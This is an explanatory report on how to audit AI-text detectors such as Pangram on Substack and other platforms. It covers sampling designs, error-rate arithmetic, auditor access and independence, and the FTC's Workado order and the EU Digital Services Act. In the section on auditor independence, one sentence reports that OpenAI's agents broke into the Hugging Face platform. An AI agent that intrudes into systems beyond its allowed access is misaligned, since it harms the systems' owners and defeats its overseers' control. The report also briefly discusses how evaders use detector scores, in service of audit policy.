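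In medicine, efficacy is how well a treatment works in a controlled trial, and effectiveness is how well it works in ordinary use. Requarth applies this distinction to Pangram. He accepts that outside tests have shown its efficacy, but not that they establish its effectiveness on Substack, where people write in many languages and use AI in odd ways.

Requarth's main complaint about the announcement is that it described nothing comparable to the requirement that American drug makers keep reporting harmful side effects after a drug goes on sale. Writers can dispute a verdict, but he knew of no plan by Substack or Pangram to estimate the overall error rate on live posts. Without such a plan, no one might notice if the tool repeatedly misjudged a particular group of writers.

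Requarth also expects the display to change how people read. Marc Watkins, who teaches writing at the University of Mississippi, spent a week with a Pangram browser extension that labelled every post in his feeds. He found himself looking at the labels instead of reading or responding to the posts. Requarth concludes that the Substack feature will do more harm than good, even though the model is accurate. Watkins's experience is weak evidence for that, since it comes from one person and Substack shows a score only on request, but it is better evidence against labels that appear automatically.

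The tests that writers have published since the launch don't fill the gap. Karo ran 159,002 words through Substack's scanner, Pangram's website and Pangram's programming interface, but all the text was one writer's work and the AI responses to it. Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, ran 80,000 words of his own writing through Pangram, which flagged none of it. Most of the words came from two novels he wrote years before ChatGPT and never published, so Pangram can't have trained on them. This is encouraging, but a detector that works on one person's style may still fail on another's.

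### What other platforms do with a score

Substack gives its readers a number and lets them decide what to do with it. According to TBPN Digest, Quora goes further and runs most submissions through Pangram to enforce a ban on AI content. This is the seller's account, and it doesn't specify whether a flagged answer is removed immediately or sent to a moderator. An auditor would need to know, because a false positive that makes readers trust a Substack writer less could get a Quora writer's whole answer removed.

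LinkedIn cuts the reach of posts it considers AI slop, and the writer may see only that fewer people read the post. Columbia Journalism Review notes that Pangram also works with Tremau, a content moderation company. Pangram's scores may therefore influence decisions on sites that have never announced that they use a detector.

The publisher World History Encyclopedia acknowledges in *Behind the Scenes* that detectors produce false positives, but it no longer considers authors whose work detectors repeatedly flag. Repeated flags are weak evidence if the errors share a cause, such as the author's style. If an author's style gives each article a 20% chance of being wrongly flagged, that author has a 62% chance of at least two false flags in ten articles.

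### Finding out who wrote the posts

Auditing a live detector is difficult mainly because nobody has a list of which posts are AI-written. Pangram's own scan of social media, published shortly before the launch, flagged 21.9% of Substack posts as AI-generated or AI-assisted. If that share rose to 30%, the cause could be more AI writing or more mistakes by the detector. To tell which, the auditor needs independent knowledge of authorship.

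#### Posting known texts

The most direct way to test the detector as Substack runs it is to publish human and AI texts of known origin and scan them as a reader would. The auditor should also run each text through Pangram's own service on the same day. If a human text scores 0% on Pangram's service and 60% on Substack, Substack is probably using a different version of the model or sending it different text. If the text scores 60% on both, the error comes from the model.

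The auditor should publish some texts in several forms, as a post, a note and a comment, because the platform may process them differently. Readers could mistake test posts for real ones, so the auditor should use the "How I make this" statement to explain the account. However, the statement could also let the platform identify the test account and treat it differently.

#### Republishing an archive

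Substack won't scan anything published before the launch, so an auditor who wanted to use an archive would have to republish the old texts with their owners' permission. Unpublished drafts are again the best choice.

Whitcomb describes a test of this kind outside Substack. A blogger called Cremieux ran 150 *Pan African Review* articles from before 2024 through Pangram to check a claim that detectors are biased against African writers. Pangram flagged none, and Spero told him that it had not been trained on the magazine. With a sample this size, the false positive rate could still be as high as 2%. The articles from 2023 may not all be human-written, but any AI text among them could not have caused a false positive.

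#### Recruiting writers

To cover current writing, an auditor can pay people who already publish on the platform to save their drafts and version histories. These writers should sign up before anyone scans their work. Otherwise the sample will over-represent people who volunteered because a detector had flagged them.

Editors also have useful records. An editor at The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), a blog about academic publishing, had edited and added text to many of the posts that readers called "100% AI-generated". That disproves the accusation as worded, but AI could still have written the first drafts. The drafts would show how much of each post came from each source.

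#### Checking flagged and unflagged posts

An auditor can also start with the live posts and investigate random samples of flagged and unflagged ones. Suppose a platform has 10,000 eligible posts, of which the detector flags 2,000. The auditor picks 200 from each group and establishes who wrote them:

| Verdict | All posts | Human / AI in the sample of 200 | Estimated human / AI in all posts |
|---|---|---|---|
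| Flagged | 2,000 | 4 / 196 | 40 / 1,960 |
| Not flagged | 8,000 | 194 / 6 | 7,760 / 240 |

The estimated false positive rate is 0.5% (40 of 7,800 human posts), and the detector caught an estimated 89% of AI posts (1,960 of 2,200). The 89% is rough because it depends on only six missed posts in the sample, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. An auditor who checked only the flagged posts would have learned that 98% of the flags were right, but not how many AI posts the detector missed.

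This method can fail if many writers don't reply. If 50 of the 200 flagged writers don't reply and three of the other 150 prove that they wrote their posts, the share of correct flags could be anywhere from 73.5% to 98.5%. The auditor should publish that range rather than assume that the writers who didn't reply used AI.

Readers probably scan posts that already sound artificial to them, so the scanned posts would include more AI text than posts in general, but also more human writing that sounds like AI. The error rate may therefore be higher among scanned posts. An outsider can scan a random sample of posts, but only Substack has the records of what readers scanned, and whether an outsider can get them may depend on the law.

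### Why appeals alone mislead

Successful appeals are an incomplete measure of a detector's errors, though a platform might prefer to count them because doing so costs almost nothing. On Substack, only the reader who asked for the check sees the result, so a wrongly flagged writer may never know to appeal. Appeals also can't measure misses, because someone whose AI text goes undetected has no reason to complain.

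Some people also contest correct verdicts. In the example above, suppose that one in ten of the 40 wrongly flagged writers appeals, as does one in 20 of the 1,960 correctly flagged writers. The platform receives four justified appeals and 98 unjustified ones. It could truthfully announce that 96% of appeals had no basis, even though 36 of the 40 wrongly flagged writers never appealed. If the appeal button became easier to find, the number of appeals would rise without any change in the detector.

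Public complaints have the same weakness. Helmur's analysis, which relied on AI to read and sort the comments, found 27 first-hand tests of detectors under a Substack post about the new tools. Most of the testers reported wrong or inconsistent results. One writer said changing a colon to a semicolon changed a verdict from AI to 100% human. Thirteen commenters said detectors had flagged texts written before generative AI existed. But people with bad results had more reason to comment, some used other detectors, and nobody can repeat the tests without the texts.

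A complaint about a detector may prove wrong when someone checks it. In October 2026 a user of X wrote that Pangram had flagged papers she wrote in 2016 and earlier. Another user traced the result to an abstract of about 200 words, and Whitcomb presents the abstract as newer than she had said. He is defending Pangram and chose his examples to embarrass its critics, so they don't show how many complaints are unfounded. A platform should investigate each complaint by asking for the text and its history, and record the outcome.

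### Indicator's test of image labels

Indicator showed in 2026 that an outsider can learn a lot about a platform's detector by posting material whose origin is known. Its reporter made more than 200 images and videos with AI tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, then posted them on five platforms that had promised to label such content.

| Platform | Share of AI content labelled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
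| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About one-third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

The reporter knew which items were AI-generated and didn't need the platforms' help. Even allowing for the sample size, Instagram probably labels no more than about 22% of material like this. A laboratory test of the labelling software wouldn't have revealed that, because whether an item got a label depended on the tool that made it, the device that uploaded it and the platform. Meta's own image generator, for example, didn't seem to attach the metadata that the industry had agreed on.

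This was Indicator's second such audit. Repeating the test showed that every platform except Instagram had improved since the first, in October.

An auditor of text detectors can copy the design with two changes. First, the auditor would vary length, formatting and type of post instead of the upload device, because image labels often rely on metadata, which pasted text doesn't carry. Second, the audit must include human-written posts, because false accusations are the main complaint. The figures above cover only AI content, so they don't show how often platforms label real photographs as AI-generated.

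### A monthly monitoring plan

The plan below would suit a small team auditing Substack from outside. The team would count a text as flagged if the scan returns a score of at least 50%, and would separately list human-written texts with any score above zero.

| Material | Amount each month | What it measures | When to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New human texts | 300, three from each of 100 recruited writers | False positives | Two or more flagged |
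| New AI texts | 200, from five current models | Share caught | Fewer than 180 caught |
| Fixed texts | 50 human and 50 AI, reposted weekly | Changes to the model or settings | Any verdict changes |
| Random live posts | 500 of more than 100 words | Share flagged and share with detection off | Either moves by more than six points |
| Follow-up of live posts | 100 flagged and 100 unflagged | Errors on ordinary posts | A writer's drafts contradict the verdict |

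The recruited writers write without AI, publish what they would have published anyway, and agree to leave detection on. At least 40 of them should be non-native English writers. The team replaces the whole panel every three months, which brings in 400 writers a year and gives the team several texts from each. If both false flags in a month are on one writer's texts, the tool may be misjudging a style. If they are on different writers' texts just after an update, the new version is more likely the cause.

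The alarm for human texts rarely goes off by chance. If errors are independent and the detector wrongly flags one human text in 10,000, it would flag two or more of the 300 texts in fewer than one month in 2,000. If it wrongly flags 1%, that would happen in about 80% of months. For the AI texts, a detector that catches 95% on average would catch fewer than 180 about once in 900 months, and one that catches 85% would fall below 180 in 97% of months.

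The audit includes fixed texts because a platform can change its detector without telling anyone. Pangram introduced version 3.0 in December 2025 and had reached version 4 by July. Reposting the texts each week avoids the risk of getting an old result that Substack has stored. The fixed texts shouldn't count towards the error rates, since the detector's maker could eventually train on them.

This comes to 1,400 scans a month, or about 47 hours at two minutes each. The panel of writers would cost more, at $25 a text or $7,500 a month. The team should publish the counts, dates and any version numbers it can establish, along with the number of writers who didn't answer. It should list appeals and their outcomes separately if Substack supplies them, and leave them out of the error rates.

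If the detector flagged none of the 3,600 human texts in a year, the upper limit on its false positive rate would be about 0.08%, or 0.75% if each of the 400 writers counts only once. Confirming Pangram's figure of one in 10,000 at this pace would take more than eight years, and the company would have replaced the model many times by then. But if an update raised the rate to 1%, the team would probably know within two months.

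## Who should audit, and with what access

The monthly monitoring plan for Substack would need a funder, because writers' fees alone would cost about $90,000 a year. Pangram and Substack could do the work more easily because they already have the records and engineers. But they have the most to lose from a bad result, and any auditor they hired would know that it could lose its next contract by writing a harsh report.

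### The argument for independent audits

The argument has four premises:

1. Makers gain from claiming high accuracy.
2. Outsiders can't check the claims, because the test data is private.
3. The costs of errors fall on writers and readers who didn't choose the tool.
4. Errors may cluster in groups of writers that nobody has tested.

The people who know a detector's real error rate may have little reason to publish it, and the people the detector harms may have no way to find it out. If so, someone with no stake in the tool should measure the rate and publish it.

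Makers gain from claiming high accuracy, but their claims may still be true. Pangram and GPTZero did well in Epoch AI's test, and OpenAI published poor figures about its own detector. Published figures can also be optimistic without a profit motive. Binoculars is an open research tool, but when Mozilla's researcher re-tested it, the false positive rate was at least 40 times the published one.

Outsiders without access to a maker's private test data can still refute a false claim by collecting a small sample of their own texts. If a maker claims one false positive in 10,000 and the detector flags three of an auditor's first 300 human-written texts, the claim is almost certainly wrong for that kind of writing. Confirming such a claim, if it were true, would take 30,000 texts or more.

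The evidence is strongest on whom detector errors harm. Sally McGraw believes she lost a job because of detectors that her client chose. A publisher that buys a detector suffers when AI text gets through, but a false flag mostly harms the rejected writer. Even a well-informed publisher may therefore accept more false flags than its writers would.

The evidence on whether errors cluster is mixed. Dutta and colleagues conclude that detectors flag liberal political discussion more often than conservative discussion, but the detailed results discussed earlier only partly support this. The small outside tests of Pangram on non-native English writers and on an African magazine provide good reason to test more groups, but no evidence against Pangram.

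The argument supports independent testing, but a legal duty to undergo it needs more justification. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, surveyed 152 auditors, researchers and advocates, and 95% wanted the law to require audits of AI systems. That is weak support for a mandate, because 56 of the respondents had worked on audits and might gain from one. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas propose routine audits of detectors, which they compare to stress tests in banking, as part of platform compliance, with published results. Platforms could then reset their thresholds before large-scale abuse began.

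### What each level of access shows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three main kinds of access. With black-box access, auditors can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access lets them see inside the model, including its weights and the calculations it performs on each input. "Outside-the-box" access covers information beyond the model itself, such as training data, documentation, internal test results and details of how a company uses the system.

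"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues that testing a system only through its inputs and outputs has limits that more queries can't remove. Such testing can show that a failure exists but can't rule out others, because nobody can try every possible input. The results also depend on which inputs the auditor thought of. And the auditor can't test the parts of a system separately. If Substack's scanner misjudges an article, the auditor can't tell whether the fault is in how the software extracts the text, how it divides the text into segments or how the model scores them. White-box access, which lets the auditor inspect the model itself, would also make it easier to attack a detector in a test, because the auditor could calculate which word changes lower the score most instead of guessing.

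*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit. Black-box tests show how a system behaves, and they work whatever its internal design. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since both accept that some questions need more access. An auditor with enough texts of known authorship can measure a detector's error rate from its outputs alone. For most questions about detectors, platform records would probably help an outside auditor more than model weights.

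In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how far one resource can replace another. They simulated audits with a neural network as the auditor, varying the auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the audited model it could see.

In one task, the auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, which resembles comparing a detector's false positive rates for native and non-native writers. More queries and a larger auditing network helped more than access to the model's internals. In another task, the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, and the auditor had to spot the fake answers. Access to the internals was decisive in this task. Both tasks used small classifiers trained for the experiment, so the exact trade-offs won't carry over to a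 commercial detector. The pattern still makes sense, because more queries help little if the answers are fake.

For a text detector, the levels of access look like this:

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The verdicts users see, and error rates on a few hundred known texts | Very low error rates, and the reasons for a verdict |
| Raw scores at volume | Low false positive rates, TPR at 1% FPR, gaps between groups, and the effect of moving the threshold | Which threshold the platform uses |
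| Thresholds and version history | Which error rates apply on the platform, and whether an update caused a change | What happened to flagged posts |
| Moderation logs | Which posts the software scanned, how many the platform hid or removed, and how appeals ended | Who wrote the posts |
| Training data | Whether the detector trained on the test texts, and which kinds of writing it rarely saw | How well it works on new writing |

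If an audit skips one level, its results from another can be misleading. Suppose an auditor measures a false positive rate of 0.1% at the maker's default threshold, but the platform uses a lower threshold with a rate of 1%. In a stream with 990,000 human-written posts, readers of the audit would expect 990 false flags when there are 9,900.

Companies resist deeper access because it could expose trade secrets or users' data. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can work through an interface that runs their tests without letting them copy the model, or in a secure room at the company, under contracts that penalise leaks. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, note that the US standards agency NIST already tests face recognition through a custom interface that protects companies' models. Another method Casper and colleagues describe would suit moderation logs. The auditor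 writes the analysis using mock records, and the company runs it on the real ones. The auditor could then receive only totals, without seeing any deleted posts, but would have to trust the company to run the analysis properly.

A company that knows which account belongs to the auditor could also treat that account better. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients rated the hospitals cleaner during inspection periods. An auditor can guard against this by sending some of the same texts from ordinary paid accounts and comparing the scores.

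### Would publishing weaknesses help evaders?

Propagandists can also read audit reports, a risk that Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) take seriously in *Media Integrity and Authentication*. Their report, written at Microsoft, covers distinguishing AI-generated images, audio and video from authentic recordings, and largely leaves out text because that area is less mature. They prefer provenance, meaning signed records of where a file came from, a technology Microsoft helped to develop. They see detectors as an additional defence for files without such records.

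Young and colleagues speculate that private detectors are right about 95% of the time on images and videos from known generators when nobody is trying to evade them. They cite research that put the precision of off-the-shelf image detectors below 70%. They also describe a paradox that applies equally to text: the better a detector gets, the more people will believe its mistakes. Their recommendations are:

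- Developers should invest in robust benchmarks that change over time and test detectors worldwide, in real conditions, in high-stakes settings and against attackers.
- Companies should examine what happens when a trusted detector fails, because some failures are unavoidable.
- Researchers should find better ways to explain a detector's predictions.
- Makers should give detection tools only to trusted partners, limit the number of queries, and withhold confidence scores.

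The advice to withhold scores conflicts with what auditors need. An attacker who changes a few words and sees the score fall from 0.97 to 0.91 knows the change helped and can keep going in that direction. If the tool shows only the label "AI", the attacker can't tell whether a change helped until the label flips. But an auditor who sees only labels can't calculate the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate or find out what a different threshold would do.

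Substack already shows percentages to any reader who asks, and Pangram sells scores to programmers. Withholding scores from auditors of such a tool would hinder the auditors and barely slow down someone trying to evade detection who has a subscription. Where scores aren't already available, the obvious compromise is to give raw scores to vetted auditors and only labels to everyone else.

Most audit findings are of no use to evaders. Publishing the false positive rate for non-native writers doesn't teach anyone how to disguise AI text, and a writer accused of using AI needs that number immediately. The risk comes mainly from publishing instructions for evading detection. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) borrows a solution from computer security, where researchers report a flaw privately and keep the details confidential for an agreed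 period, usually 90 days.

For example, Indicator could have reported that one type of AI text got past Pangram 86% of the time, and revealed three months later that the texts used rhyme and repetition. Readers couldn't have checked the claim in the meantime, so a second auditor should receive the method in confidence. If the detector's maker fixes the flaw sooner, the auditor can publish the method sooner. US accounting regulators go much further and keep some of the faults they find in audit firms private if the firm fixes them within 12 months. Twelve months would be far too long for detectors, since Pangram went from version 3.3 to version 4 in about two months.

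Secrecy protects a detector only until someone else finds a flaw, and deBoer found one in about fifteen minutes. Defenders can benefit a lot from finding flaws first. In an experiment by Young and colleagues, training an image detector on attack images cut the success rate of attacks from 41% to 2%. This result is for images, and new kinds of attack may still work.

### Updates, existing tests and small platforms

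A detector may be replaced within a few months of being audited, and Jabarian and Imas say they don't expect their own results to stay constant. This is a good reason to repeat audits and to record which version each result applies to. Old results keep some value, because people may still be disputing accusations based on an old version. Makers could help by keeping each version available to auditors for a year after replacing it.

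Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, apply audit methods to the detectors that academic journals and conferences might use. They argue that a benchmark should be a recipe instead of a fixed set of texts, which would make audits easier to repeat. The recipe specifies the human drafts, the AI tools and prompts, the editing steps and the rule that the detector is supposed to enforce. When a new model comes out, anyone can follow the recipe again. If a newsroom starts allowing AI grammar correction, it can relabel the same texts under the new rule.

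Even with repeat audits, a version of a detector may not last long enough for anyone to confirm a very low error rate. Repeat audits are much better at catching large changes and broken promises. Raji and colleagues note that recurring audits showed Facebook was still discriminating in job and housing advertisements after it had said it would stop.

Academics and journalists already test detectors and have produced most of the useful evidence so far, but they can usually reach only the public product. Indicator could count missing labels on Instagram without the company's help, but nobody outside LinkedIn can count the human-written posts that lost readers because its software mistook them for slop. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, half of the 16 third-party auditors lacked necessary access to data or technical parts of the system, as did 58% of the 12 auditors working under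 contract. None of the companies' 11 internal auditors had this problem, though all three groups were small.

Outside auditors also have no obligation to repeat an audit. A researcher may move on after publishing, and Substack has announced no monitoring plan of its own. Raji and colleagues worry that relying on academics would favour questions that are new enough to publish over questions that matter to the people affected. For example, it would be useful for a newspaper to know whether the June version of a detector still works on crime reports, but that question would be a poor topic for a second paper.

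One fair objection to a uniform rule is that it would burden small platforms. Raji and colleagues cite an estimate that American public companies spend an average of $2.2 million on financial reporting under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A small forum couldn't afford that, but it wouldn't need a full audit. If it uses Pangram's default settings, it can rely on a published audit of Pangram and check that its own scanner gives the same results as Pangram on 100 texts. At about 2.3 cents a scan, running the texts through both would cost less than $5.

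A platform that changes the threshold or removes posts automatically should do more, whatever its size. In the same survey, 53% favoured a similar distinction, with mandatory audits only for high-stakes systems, and 42% wanted them for all AI systems.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A paid audit can make a product look trustworthy without examining it closely. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit it. The audit looked at the documentation for one assessment and didn't independently evaluate HireVue's data or models. Critics said HireVue misrepresented the results. The company also made people sign a confidentiality agreement before reading the report. Cathy O'Neil, who runs ORCAA, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that she can't demand disclosure because clients "simply won't hire me".

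Its competitor pymetrics was more open and published its audit in full at an academic conference. But the company had paid for the study and several of its employees were co-authors, so other researchers objected when it advertised the result as a third-party audit.

Evidence from other industries suggests that who pays an auditor affects the findings. Raji and colleagues describe a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when a central fund paid them instead of the companies they inspected. They also cite research showing that car owners who can choose their inspector tend to choose a lenient one, and a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits in which inspectors were more lenient at places they had inspected before. The randomised trial is the strongest evidence because it assigned auditors to the new system at random. Nobody has run such a trial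 on auditors of AI detectors, but there is no obvious reason they would resist the same pressure.

*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes an auditing industry driven largely by traditional audit firms, standards bodies, share prices and venture capital. Companies in that market can shop around for a favourable opinion, which Casper and colleagues warn could make audits weaker over time. Even a legal requirement to be audited may not prevent this if the company still picks the auditor, as the EU's original proposal for the Digital Services Act allowed.

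Raji and colleagues recommend that a regulator or an accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay the auditor. An oversight board would set the rules and could discipline auditors, make them rotate between clients and stop them from selling other services to the companies they audit. However, each new auditor would have to learn how the system works, and studies disagree about the benefits of rotation.

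A central fund for detector audits might not need to be large. By GPTZero's count, its browser extension had scanned 43 million posts. A levy of a fifth of a cent per scan would have raised $86,000, close to a year of writers' fees under the monitoring plan.

Accreditation is more controversial. Raji and colleagues favour it, but 75 of the 152 people in the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues ranked it last among possible regulations. Accreditation could become a formality, and it could exclude journalists and community groups. But auditors need common standards. In one study that Raji and colleagues cite, food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code, and other research found that training and peer review improved consistency. Detector auditors could similarly disagree about whether a proofread article is human-written. A reasonable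 compromise would require accreditation for access to moderation logs and let anyone test the public product.

An auditor the company doesn't pay still isn't fully independent if the company controls the questions. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could examine only seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. An auditor who accepts such terms should publish them with the findings.

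### Protecting people who test

An auditor of a live detector may have to break a platform's rules. Posting AI text on Quora violates the site's ban on such text, and using software to collect a random sample of posts may violate a site's terms of service. Raji and colleagues report that Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising, and that the German group AlgorithmWatch faced legal threats over its research on Instagram.

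Longpre and colleagues propose that companies that make generative AI offer two protections to people who test their systems in good faith and follow their disclosure rules. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue these testers. Under a technical safe harbour, it promises not to suspend their accounts for the testing. A lawsuit is the bigger threat, but a suspension can also end a study. The image generator Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist without warning or explanation while the artist was investigating whether it copied protected work. An auditor suspended from a detector could no longer resubmit a fixed set of texts to check whether the tool had changed.

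The company shouldn't be the only judge of whether a researcher is acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers, much as the University of Michigan has done for access to Meta's data, and that suspended researchers be able to appeal through a transparent process. In return, researchers would avoid harming users, leave other people's private data alone and report flaws promptly.

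These promises would be voluntary and wouldn't protect anyone from criminal charges or from companies that hadn't made them. But companies do sometimes respond to such requests. OpenAI extended its existing protection to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal. Both the detector's maker and the platform would need to agree, because an auditor testing Pangram on Substack uses both companies' services.

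Writers whose work is falsely flagged also need somewhere to report it. Raji and colleagues recommend a national system for reporting harm from algorithms, similar to those for drug side effects and aviation safety. They warn that people in poorer neighbourhoods complain less about problems such as bad streets. Reports of false flags may be uneven in the same way, but an auditor could still use them to decide what to test next. For example, ten complaints about flagged recipes would justify testing the detector on several hundred recipes of known authorship.

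### What an audit report should contain

An audit helps outsiders only if they can read it. When Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked 43 auditors for links to their work, seven linked to some documentation and only four to results. Several of the others cited client confidentiality.

Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia point out that a sentence such as "The detector returned 0.87" gives the accused writer nothing to dispute. They want each number reported with the rule it relates to and the conditions under which it holds. An auditor can write findings this way: "Version 4.0 flagged two of 3,000 unedited English news articles, each by a different reporter. The false positive rate was 0.07%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01% to 0.24%. We did not test articles under 100 words."

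A credible report on a detector should include at least the following:

1. The claim under test, the definition of an AI-written text and the highest acceptable error rate, all fixed before the auditor saw any results.
2. The detector's version, the test dates, the threshold and any platform settings the auditor could establish.
3. The source of every set of texts, the proof of authorship, the lengths and languages, the AI models and prompts, and the chance that the detector trained on any of the texts.
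4. The number of human texts flagged and AI texts missed, out of how many, with confidence intervals and separate results for each kind of writing and group of writers.
5. The same counts after each kind of edit, for both human and AI texts.
6. What the platform does with a flag, and the expected precision at several plausible base rates.
7. The access the auditor asked for, received and was unable to get, along with any limits on the questions.
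8. Who chose and paid the auditor, any free software or other ties to the companies involved, and who could change the report before publication.
9. Any weakness the auditor is keeping confidential, in general terms, with the date on which the details will come out.
10. The maker's and the platform's responses, what they promised to fix and by when. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 80% of auditors had recommended changes that companies never made.
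11. The data and code, or a way for another auditor to check them if privacy or copyright prevents publication.

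## What the law requires of detector makers and platforms

The law seldom requires anyone to measure a detector's error rate, so an outside auditor who wants to know it usually has to measure it. In the United States, a company that advertises an accuracy figure needs evidence for it. The European Union requires many platforms to report the error rates of their automated moderation, and the largest ones to pay for a yearly audit. Laws on labelling AI content mostly apply to the companies whose models produce it, and some of these laws don't cover text.

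### The Workado case

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, brought a case against Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, over an accuracy claim. Until June 2024, Workado advertised its AI Content Detector as 98% accurate on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. Anyone could use the tool a limited number of times for free, and for about a year the company sold unlimited use for $49 a month.

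According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had not built, trained or tested the model behind the tool. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis, and it was free to download. They had trained it on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, but Workado told customers that the training material included blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries. The advertised figure, 98.3% before rounding, came from the students' own tests on academic text.

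The students had also published much worse results for non-academic text. The model's best accuracy there was 74.5%, and it caught only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it described the second figure as 53% accuracy in independent testing, and an official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". This is misleading because 53.2% is the model's true positive rate, the share of AI texts it correctly flagged. A coin toss would flag half of the AI texts but also half of the human ones. If both figures came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model flagged only about 4% of the human texts. The testing was independent of Workado, but the students were testing their own model.

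The 98% claim was still indefensible for a tool sold mainly to marketers. The complaint mentions wrongly accused students and journalists' rejected articles as possible harms, but it gives no false positive rate. Workado advertised false positives as a strength. Its website said the tool was so good that "it will even flag human-written text as AI if it sounds robotic".

#### What counts as evidence

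Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC approved the final order 3–0 and issued it on 21 August 2025. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, Workado may make claims about how well a product detects AI content only if they are not misleading and "competent and reliable evidence" supports them.

Such evidence can be tests or other research. Qualified people must have conducted and objectively evaluated the research, using methods their profession generally accepts as giving accurate results. The evidence must also be sufficient in quality, quantity and timeliness each time Workado makes the claim. A test of one version of a detector therefore probably wouldn't justify advertising a very different version two years later.

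The order also lists the records that Workado must keep about any test it relies on:

- the test protocol, any changes to it, and the reasons for the chosen methods and metrics
- the test data, where it came from and how it divides between classes, such as human and AI text
- how the preparation of the test data differed from that of the training data
- the steps taken to keep training texts out of the test
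- the reasons why the test data suits the way customers will use the product
- the statistical analysis, including early results and tables of right and wrong verdicts

The fifth item would have exposed the problem with the 98% claim, because nobody could have explained why research abstracts were a suitable test for marketing copy. An outside auditor could use the whole list as a request for documents.

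Workado must also keep evidence that contradicts its claims, including customer complaints, for five years after it last makes those claims. The FTC can demand records on ten days' notice and can pose as a customer. Each violation could cost the company up to $53,088, and the order normally lasts 20 years.

#### What the order leaves untouched

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, supported the order but asked the FTC to also make Workado submit its algorithms to independent third-party testing. It argued that an average customer can't test an accuracy claim (EPIC, 2025). The Center for AI and Digital Policy made the same request, and also wanted Workado to publish on its website how effective its detectors are. The FTC declined both requests, replying that evidence can include independent testing but that the order already dealt adequately with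 the conduct in the complaint.

The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes a duty for Workado to post a statement of its supporting evidence within a day of making a claim. Neither the proposed order (the FTC's *Decision and Order*, 2025) nor the final order includes this duty. Both still refer to a "Public Statement" provision that neither contains, so the drafters probably removed it late and overlooked the reference. Customers can therefore see the evidence only if Workado or the FTC releases it.

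The order binds only Workado, its staff and its successors. Other detector makers are still subject to the general ban on deceptive business practices that the FTC used in this case. A maker that advertises no performance figures could avoid this kind of violation without testing anything.

The order also sets no maximum error rate or minimum number of test texts. It leaves the size of the test to professional standards, even for a claim of one false positive in 10,000.

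The order required Workado to email its subscribers about the settlement, but not to pay a fine or refund them. A writer who lost work because a client used the tool would get no compensation, and would get the email only if they were a subscriber.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services and places more duties on larger ones. A platform that uses Pangram's detector may have to report on how well the detector works, but the DSA doesn't regulate Pangram as a detector maker.

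Whether the duties described below apply depends on whether the platform is using the detector for "content moderation", which the Act defines as finding and acting on material that is illegal or breaks the platform's rules. Quora bans AI content, so using Pangram to enforce the ban should count. Substack allows AI text and shows a score only to the reader who asks for it, so its use of a detector probably doesn't count. LinkedIn is a harder case. It is moderating if it reduces the reach of "AI slop" because such posts break its rules, but the duties may not apply if it simply ranks dull posts lower.

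#### Article 15: accuracy and error rates

Article 15, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires platforms to publish regular reports on their moderation. These reports must describe the platform's automated tools, their precise purposes and any safeguards, and give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Micro and small companies are exempt unless they run a very large platform.

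The Act doesn't define accuracy or error, a problem that Wei (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, examines. The earlier example of 10,000 posts shows how much freedom this leaves. The detector flagged 2,000 posts, 40 of them wrongly, and missed 240 AI posts. Four wrongly flagged writers appealed successfully. A platform could report any of these figures:

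| What the platform counts | "Error rate" |
|---|---|
| Successful appeals, as a share of flagged posts | 0.2% |
| Wrongly flagged posts, as a share of human posts | 0.5% |
| Wrongly flagged posts, as a share of flagged posts | 2% |
| All mistakes, as a share of all posts | 2.8% |
| Missed posts, as a share of AI posts | 11% |

The first figure is the lowest, and the only one that doesn't require finding out who wrote a sample of posts. Wei argues for reading "accuracy" as precision and recall (recall is another name for the true positive rate). For this detector, precision would be 98% and recall 89%. Those figures would be much better than an undefined error rate, but a writer would still want the false positive rate.

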